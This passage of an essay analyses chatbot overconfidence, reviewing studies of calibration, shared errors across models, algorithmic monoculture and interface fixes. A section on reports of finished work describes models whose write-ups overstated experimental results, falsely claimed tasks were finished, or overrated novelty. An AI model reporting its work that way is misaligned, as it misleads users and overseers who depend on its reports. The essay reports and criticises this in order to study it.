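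*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people count overlapping information twice. On a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68. Raising the stakes barely changed this (0.65), but the median fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task. So people can allow for a shared source when it is easy to see how the information overlaps. The overlap is seldom easy to see when the shared source is a chatbot, because people may not mention that they used one.

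Agreement among AIs also persuades people. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time. Participants relied too much on the advice when the models largely agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform. People were more accurate with three models than with one, but five gave no further improvement. These models had different strengths by design, so their agreement was better evidence than agreement among three people using the same chatbot.

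A user's own opinion can also rest on some of the same evidence as the chatbot's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's advice as independent of what she already knows, when both draw partly on the same evidence. If the overlap is large enough and the AI weak enough, she makes worse decisions with its advice than without it, even though the advice contains some new information. The woman might read on a website that the remedy is safe, and then take the chatbot's "yes" as confirmation when that answer is based on the same website.

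### How similar different models' mistakes are

Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people collected from OpenAI's GPT models with their own prompts, asking each question 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for everyone who asked. But typically only two or three people asked each question, and a few questions may have had faulty answer keys.

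Asking a different model may not catch a mistake, because models often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but asking another model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

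Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how much agreement they would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Ding used a stricter comparison that allowed for each model's habits, such as avoiding option D. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, or 71%, compared with an expected 38%.

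Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated shared errors into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on another. If n advisers' errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

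People's errors also overlap, but less. Kohli estimates that human panels on the same task were worth 5.8 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 if each panel had ten people. The next table applies these correlations to three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. It assumes that all three give the same answer for the same reason in a share r of cases and answer independently in the rest.

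| Three advisers | Error correlation | Majority right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 78% | 37% | 93% |
| Three people | 0.08 | 78% | 42% | 88% |
| Three different models | 0.39 | 75% | 62% | 78% |
| One model, same answer each time | 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Using different models recovers over half the benefit of a majority vote, but unanimous agreement among them is much weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's figure for humans is for strangers, and three friends who read the same news and ask each other for advice would probably share more errors.

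Other tasks give different correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between two estimates of a quantity by the same model, and 0.37 to 0.60 between different models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people. But Spiro's measure can make forecasters look more alike than they are, because it subtracts the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

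Multiple-choice tests may also understate how often all models get the same question wrong, and most people ask chatbots open questions instead. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, for almost every multiple-choice question at least one model chose the right answer. When models had to write their own answers to science questions from the same set, sometimes all of them were wrong.

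AI advice doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants made less similar mistakes when they had an AI's help than when they worked without it. A score for shared errors was 26 with help and 47 without, and the participants with help gained more from majority voting. The AI probably helped people avoid some mistakes that many of them would have made alone. Spiro also found no significant sign that models' errors had spread to forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release, though the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

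### Better for each person, worse for the group

A shared adviser can make a group less accurate even if the adviser is more accurate than any member. Suppose three relatives settle questions by majority vote. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a chatbot is right 75% of the time. Each relative would be right more often by adopting the chatbot's answer. But if all three adopt it, the family is right 75% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they had voted on their own opinions.

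*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result for firms that compete to hire. Two firms choose from the same applicants. They go in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A firm can have a human evaluator rank the applicants, or it can use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

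If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the runner-up on the list the first firm used. With its own evaluator, it would get the highest-ranked remaining applicant on a new list, which might correct a mistake in the first list. The proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best applicant, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. The second firm must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate list, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

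Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that leads the two firms to hire worse people in total when both use it than when neither does. Each firm still does best to use it, whatever the other does, because it gains a little by doing so. But it also leaves its rival with worse applicants, and the rival loses more than the firm gains.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. An algorithm that is accurate enough improves the total, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the best applicants available. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in its model of a hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem also depends on competition. It could apply to people who ask a chatbot which flat to rent or which shares to buy, but not to people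 who ask which cold remedy to take, because one person taking the right remedy doesn't leave anyone else with a worse one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's algorithm gives no estimate of its own accuracy, so their proof doesn't depend on overconfidence. But overconfidence could make matters worse in the family's case. The relatives might keep their own opinions if the chatbot said it was 75% sure, but give them up if it said 95%.

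### Testing and correcting one model

A shared adviser is much easier to test. Kim and colleagues had each model's answers to more than 12,000 questions, enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within about 0.8 points. With 50 answers from a friend, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to tell whether he was 10 points overconfident. Spiro's 568 questions were enough to show that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Some people, such as regular forecasters, also have long records, but few doctors record how sure they were each time a friend asked for advice.

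Good test results don't guarantee that a model will be well calibrated in use. Users' questions may differ from the test questions, and the model may have seen the test answers in training. Spiro suspected the latter for 27% of the forecasting questions.

A developer can also correct one model for everyone. Suppose users ask a chatbot a million questions a day, take its stated confidence at face value, and would trust it the right amount if it didn't exaggerate. Ten points of overconfidence would then lead to 10,000 extra wrong answers a day (0.01 × 1,000,000). A single update that removed the exaggeration would prevent them all, though a bad update would reach everyone just as quickly. Separate friends who were equally overconfident would give as many extra wrong answers to a million questions, but someone would have to correct each friend individually.

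Shared mistakes may also be discovered sooner. If one chatbot's advice makes hundreds of people ill in the same way, doctors may notice the pattern and trace it to the chatbot. If hundreds of different friends gave the advice that caused the same number of illnesses, the cases could look unrelated.

Correcting a model's overconfidence doesn't immediately help users who had learned to discount the old version's confidence, because they will at first discount the new version's too. They will trust it 10 points too little and lose 0.01, the same amount that a user who fully believed the old version lost.

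## How much overconfidence developers should tolerate

Developers can turn the loss formula into a limit on overconfidence once they decide how much loss they will accept. In the model, a user's expected loss per question is (f/2)(e + kδ)². If L is the largest acceptable loss, then

δ ≤ (√(2L/f) − e)/k

Suppose a developer will accept ten extra wrong answers per thousand questions, so L = 0.01. With f = 2, the square root is 0.10, so users can overestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 10 percentage points in total. If they take its stated confidence at face value (k = 1), the chatbot can be 5 points overconfident when users already trust it 5 points too much, or 15 points overconfident when they trust it 5 points too little.

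| Acceptable loss (L) | Prior trust error (e) | Responsiveness (k) | Most overconfidence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.05 | 1 | 5 points |
| 0.01 | −0.05 | 1 | 15 points |
| 0.01 | +0.05 | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 0.0025 | +0.05 | 1 | none |
| 0.0001 | +0.05 | 1 | none; at least 4 points of underconfidence needed |

The same formula shows when an AI needs a stricter limit than a person. If users trust a chatbot 4 points more than an equally accurate friend, and respond equally to both advisers' confidence, the chatbot's limit is 4 points lower. If the friend is a doctor whom users trust 4 points more than the chatbot, the doctor's limit is lower. Nobody has measured e and k well enough to use real values in the formula, so these limits are only illustrations.

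δ also has a lower limit, because an adviser who sounds too unsure causes losses too. With L = 0.01 and k = 1, users who trust the chatbot 5 points too much need δ to be between −15 and +5 points, and users who trust it 5 points too little need it to be between −5 and +15. Any setting from −5 to +5 keeps both groups within the limit, but eliminating one group's loss requires the setting in that range that is worst for the other group.

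With larger errors in trust, no single setting works. If one group trusts the chatbot 15 points too much and another 15 points too little, the first needs at least 5 points of underconfidence and the second at least 5 points of overconfidence. When the groups are equal in size, their average loss is e² + δ² (with f = 2 and k = 1). Calibration (δ = 0) is therefore the best single setting for a mixed audience, but it doesn't reduce the e² term.

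### How overconfident models are now

Researchers have found anything from slight underconfidence to more than 50 points of overconfidence, depending on the model and, even more, on the questions.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on yes-or-no reasoning questions generated by a program, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). People who answered some of the same questions were about as accurate as GPT-4o but overestimated their accuracy by only 4 points. By the formula, with f = 2, k = 1 and no prior trust error, 20 points of overconfidence harm a user 25 times as much as 4 points do.

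People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o at the same stated confidence. They differed when confidence was lower. When confidence fell by 10 points, people's accuracy fell by only about 5 points, so their overconfidence shrank, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and o1 fell by about 25 points. When either model gave an answer with less than full confidence, users should have trusted it much less than its stated confidence suggested.

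Cash and colleagues found a much smaller difference in overconfidence between people and chatbots. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*, they compared people with four chatbots on trivia, a drawing game and predictions about American football and the Oscars. Both groups were overconfident, though the chatbots' confidence was slightly more accurate. But people lowered their estimates after doing badly, and the chatbots often didn't. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.

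These models are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, each model was given a person's sex and an age they had reached. It guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while ordinary chat models were overconfident.

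In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used a harder test. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. It then tried to solve them. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after the researchers removed those that were badly stated or already solved.

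| Adviser and task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, reasoning questions (Sun and colleagues) | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 11 models, six sets of questions (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Reasoning models, age at death | 53.5% | 54.2% | −1 point |
| Chat models, age at death | 66.5% | 52.8% | 14 points |
| All models, age at death to within a year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 25 points |
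| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, unsolved problems (Khaitan and colleagues) | 61.7% | 10.3% | 51 points |

The last figure probably exaggerates how overconfident the model would be on problems that someone else chose. The model listed only problems it predicted it would solve, so the list was bound to include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. Mathematicians who pick their own problems are prone to the same error, but Khaitan and colleagues didn't test any mathematicians.

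The same model can be underconfident on one test and very overconfident on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions on topics such as mental arithmetic and the exact wording of famous books. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Its Brier score of 0.103 tied for best among the models and was close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

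The same Claude model did badly on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard academic questions. An online encyclopedia's article on the test gives the model's accuracy as 34% and its calibration error as 46%. Scale AI, which publishes the results, calculates this error from the gaps between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, giving large gaps extra weight. Calibration error can reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, but with so many wrong answers it must be mostly overconfidence here. Some of it may come from mistakes in the answer key. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

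Developers could easily meet a limit on a model's average overconfidence by testing the model on easy questions. A useful limit would apply separately to each subject and level of difficulty. It is also hard to base a limit on how overconfident human experts are, since Sun and colleagues tested online participants and ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested a single volunteer.

### Poor calibration with useful discrimination

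A model can overstate its chances badly and still give useful information about which answers to trust. Khaitan and colleagues' model estimated its chance of solving each problem beforehand. In 71% of pairings of a problem it solved with one it didn't, it had given the solved problem the higher chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones.

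The stated chances were also wrong by a fairly constant amount.

| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Subtracting 50 points from every figure would have brought each of the first four rows within 7 points of the truth. There were only nine successes, so the right correction for another set of problems could be quite different. Still, a developer with enough test results can subtract a constant exaggeration, though this doesn't make the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

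*ConfidenceBench* doesn't separate calibration from discrimination, because the Brier score rewards both, along with accuracy. The human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. If the volunteer had stated 70.5% confidence on every question, average confidence would have matched accuracy exactly, but the Brier score would have been 0.208, about twice the actual score (lower is better). So the volunteer did well mainly by being less confident in the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

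Models may already have better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right. The model's stated confidence follows a separate, almost unrelated pattern of activity. When the researchers altered the model's activity so that its stated confidence matched the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially in every model they tested. If the method works as well in commercial chatbots, developers could reduce overconfidence without teaching a model anything new.

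### Overstated reports of finished work

People increasingly ask AI models to do a job and report back. If a model reports success without hedging, its stated confidence is in effect 100%, so its overconfidence is the share of those reports that are false. A limit of 5 percentage points would allow one false report in twenty.

For "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. Someone who can't repeat the experiments has to judge the results mostly by the write-up, much as a patient has to judge a doctor's advice mostly by the doctor's tone.

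A model can also exaggerate the importance of work it has really done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams of people worked on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overrated minor variations on existing work.

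Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document of test results published with the models, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But the test's ten-point score combines how often the behaviour occurred with how serious it was, so readers can't convert it into a percentage of false reports or tell whether the model meets a limit such as one in twenty.

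### What developers say they aim for

Leading developers say they want calibrated models, but their main public statements set no numerical limit on overconfidence. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks them to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has ranked possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how unsure a model should be before it hedges.

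A 2025 paper from OpenAI comes closer to a number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is

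q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is right 85% of the time would do better to say "I don't know".

Anthropic already uses a version of this rule with t = 0.5. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines to answer. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly lower than its predecessor Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

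This score rewards a model for declining questions it would get wrong, but not for stating the right confidence in the answers it gives, since the score is the same whether the model calls them certain or likely. A model could score 0.57 by getting 57% of the questions right and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards from September 2026 don't seem to give calibration much prominence. The honesty tests in Anthropic's card cover factual errors, contradicting one's own beliefs under pressure, favouring text by other copies of Claude, and copying answers, but don't compare stated confidence with accuracy. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test under "Hallucinations", on cases that users had flagged, and has no heading for calibration. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude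 Mythos Preview, did count calibration as part of honesty, according to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Developers could fill this gap with little effort by publishing their models' stated confidence and accuracy side by side for each subject they test.

### Changing the model or changing how people use it

Developers can reduce users' losses by making a model less overconfident (lowering δ), correcting people's prior trust in it (bringing e closer to zero), or making people respond less to its stated confidence (lowering k). The next table compares these options for different users, with k initially 1 and f = 2.

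| User and chatbot | Loss now | Loss without overconfidence | Loss with correct prior trust | Loss with half the responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it 5 points too much; 10 points overconfident | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Trusts it 15 points too much; 5 points overconfident | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0306 |
| Trusts it 5 points too little; 10 points overconfident | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0 |

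For users who trust the chatbot too much, removing the larger error helps most. The user in the last row trusts it too little. Halving her responsiveness removes her loss, because the exaggeration she still believes offsets her distrust. Teaching her to trust the chatbot properly quadruples the loss, because her distrust had offset part of the exaggeration. Developers should therefore fix overconfidence before trying to persuade doubtful users to trust a model more.

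Lowering k also has a drawback that the model leaves out. A user who ignores stated confidence altogether is safe from exaggeration, but she loses any help that stated confidence could have given her in deciding which answers to check.

Trials of warnings and other changes to how a chatbot presents its advice have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and could change their answers. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to check the information, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or without its final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

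Highlighting helped people reject bad advice on the logic questions, and so did leaving out the answer. On the bean task, leaving out the answer helped people ignore bad advice but also led them to use good advice less. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04, not adjusted for multiple comparisons). Bo and colleagues suspect that people would stop noticing the reminder if they saw it under every answer.

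Showing users a probability doesn't reliably help either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles or law-school logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. On the logic questions, people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, 47% when they also saw its probabilities, and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation from the model. On the visual puzzles, accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% with every kind of advice, and the differences could have been due to chance. Each group had only 20 people.

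Even when explanations helped, people still followed many of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong on a logic question, people who read its explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, explanations of visual puzzles made 27 people more confident without making them more accurate.

Showing people a model's confidence can do harm if the model is overconfident. Sun and colleagues showed people a model's answers to the reasoning questions and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, whether or not people also saw the model's confidence. But people's overconfidence in their own answers rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. Answers that the model gave with 80% to 90% confidence didn't make people more accurate, but still made them more confident.

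Adapting to each user seems more promising. Srinivasan and Thomason tested assistants that adapted their explanations to each user's trust, including one that was about 8 points overconfident on science questions. Giving reasons to distrustful users helped most with the overconfident assistant, partly because more users had come to distrust it. When users saw reasons for doubt after every answer, the trusting ones did worse than if they had never seen any. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance on a calibrated assistant, but telling distrustful users that "the AI is thinking" did not reduce under-reliance. These trials were also small, with 20 to 30 people per group.

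Immediate feedback worked better in the dot-colour experiment, where it removed the harm from overconfidence within 50 questions, but a chatbot can't give users feedback on whether a remedy was safe if it lacks that information. Reducing overconfidence in the model itself is more dependable because it reaches every user at once, takes none of their time and doesn't require the developer to guess how much each of them trusts the chatbot. Changes to the interface can still help correct trust that would be misplaced even in a calibrated model.

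### Holding AI to the standard for human experts

Developers could allow a chatbot as much overconfidence as society tolerates in a human expert. The best argument for this is that a wrong answer about a cold remedy does the same damage whoever gives it. In the experiments on doctors and recruiters described earlier, wrong advice did about as much harm when it was labeled as coming from a human as when it was labeled as coming from an AI. If people respond equally to both sources, a stricter rule for AI would be hard to justify, and it could delay the release of a chatbot that gives better advice than the experts its users can afford.

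The main objection to copying a human standard is that none exists. Few professions record how sure their members were and how often they were right, and Sun and colleagues' figure of 4 points comes from ordinary people answering reasoning questions. Society may also tolerate overconfidence in doctors only because it is hard to measure and correct. It would be odd to excuse the same fault in an AI, where developers can measure and correct it.

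Allowing an AI and a human adviser the same degree of overconfidence would lead to unequal harm wherever people trust them differently. It would be fairer to hold both to the same expected loss and let the permitted overconfidence vary.

### A stricter standard for AI

There is a case for holding AI to a stricter standard than human advisers even if people trust it no more than they trust a doctor. One model is easier to test and correct than thousands of separate advisers, so developers can reduce its overconfidence with far less effort. Overconfidence can also do more harm when several people unknowingly repeat the same model's answer. Anthropic's constitution similarly argues that because Claude talks to so many people, small lapses in honesty that seem harmless in one conversation could badly damage trust in it overall.

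The main danger of a strict limit is that developers will meet it by making a model hedge every answer. In the city experiment, underconfidence lowered people's accuracy slightly more than the same amount of overconfidence did. Hedging can do even more harm when the model is much more accurate than its users, because they then reject good advice. A model that declines to answer whenever it is uncertain will also withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones.

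A strict standard should therefore limit underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 includes a score for "overly hedged answers", but only on politically or socially sensitive topics. A measure of underconfidence on ordinary factual questions would be more useful here.

Developers also have a commercial reason to resist calibrating their chatbots. People in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment rated confident advice as more useful, largely regardless of whether it was right, so a company that calibrated its chatbot could lose users to one that didn't. A standard that applied to all developers would remove this disadvantage.

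### Deliberate overstatement

If users trust a model too little, a developer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. The formula supports this when e is negative, and so does the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which inflated confidence generally made people more accurate. If a wary patient would otherwise ignore sound advice, a slightly exaggerated number might help her more than an accurate one.

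The first problem is dishonesty. A developer who knows an answer has a 70% chance of being right but has the chatbot say 80% is deceiving the user, even if the aim is to help her. Anthropic's constitution rules this out for Claude. Getting the user's consent would defeat the purpose, because once she knew about the exaggeration she would subtract the extra 10 points.

She may also use the number to decide how much money or effort to stake on an answer. Sun and colleagues analyse a person who must choose both the answer and the stake. If she is too sure, she stakes too much. Her expected payoff can fall even though the advice has made her more likely to be right, because greater accuracy encourages her to stake still more, and each extra pound or hour is harder for her to give up than the last. The gains in accuracy that Vodrahalli and colleagues found therefore don't show that people would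 be better off with inflated confidence when they have to act on it.

Developers usually have an honest alternative to secretly raising the confidence percentage an assistant reports. Srinivasan and Thomason gave distrustful users reasons for the assistant's answers, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. This remedy is also imperfect, because some of the reasons supported wrong answers, but users could at least examine the reasons and reject them, which they can't do with a secretly raised percentage.

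### Limits that depend on stakes and feedback

The formula most directly supports varying the limit with the situation. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula loses little if it is wrong and finds out within seconds, and that experience will soon correct her e and reduce her k. A developer can therefore accept a larger L. Someone who asks about a drug interaction could lose a great deal and may never find out that the advice was wrong, so 10 points of overconfidence that might be only a nuisance in a spreadsheet answer might be unacceptable here.

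However, if a chatbot's "80% sure" answers are right 80% of the time about medicines but 70% of the time about spreadsheets, users have to learn a different correction for each subject. They get plenty of feedback on spreadsheets, so they will learn to discount the chatbot's confidence there and then wrongly discount it about medicines too. Many conversations also mix high and low stakes, and a chatbot may not have enough information to tell them apart. For example, a user who asks about a cold remedy may not mention that she takes blood-pressure tablets.

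The best policy is to aim for accurate confidence on every subject and use the stakes to decide how much testing a model needs, how much remaining error is acceptable and how sure the chatbot must be before it recommends acting. "80%" then means the same thing on every subject. The chatbot also doesn't need to exaggerate its confidence for wary users or understate it for trusting ones, because reasons and pauses can help them instead.

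In the earlier example, taking an unsafe cold remedy was 19 times as bad as going without a safe one, so the woman should take it only if the chance that it is safe is above 95%. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives the same threshold, since a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer corresponds to t = 0.95. If the true chance is 90%, a chatbot that says 93% still leads her to the right decision, which is not to take the remedy, while one that says 97% leads her to take it. For this question, the developer can tolerate less than 5 points of overconfidence if she believes the number the chatbot gives. A well-designed chatbot would tell her that the remedy has about a 90% chance of being safe, but that she should check with a pharmacist before taking it.
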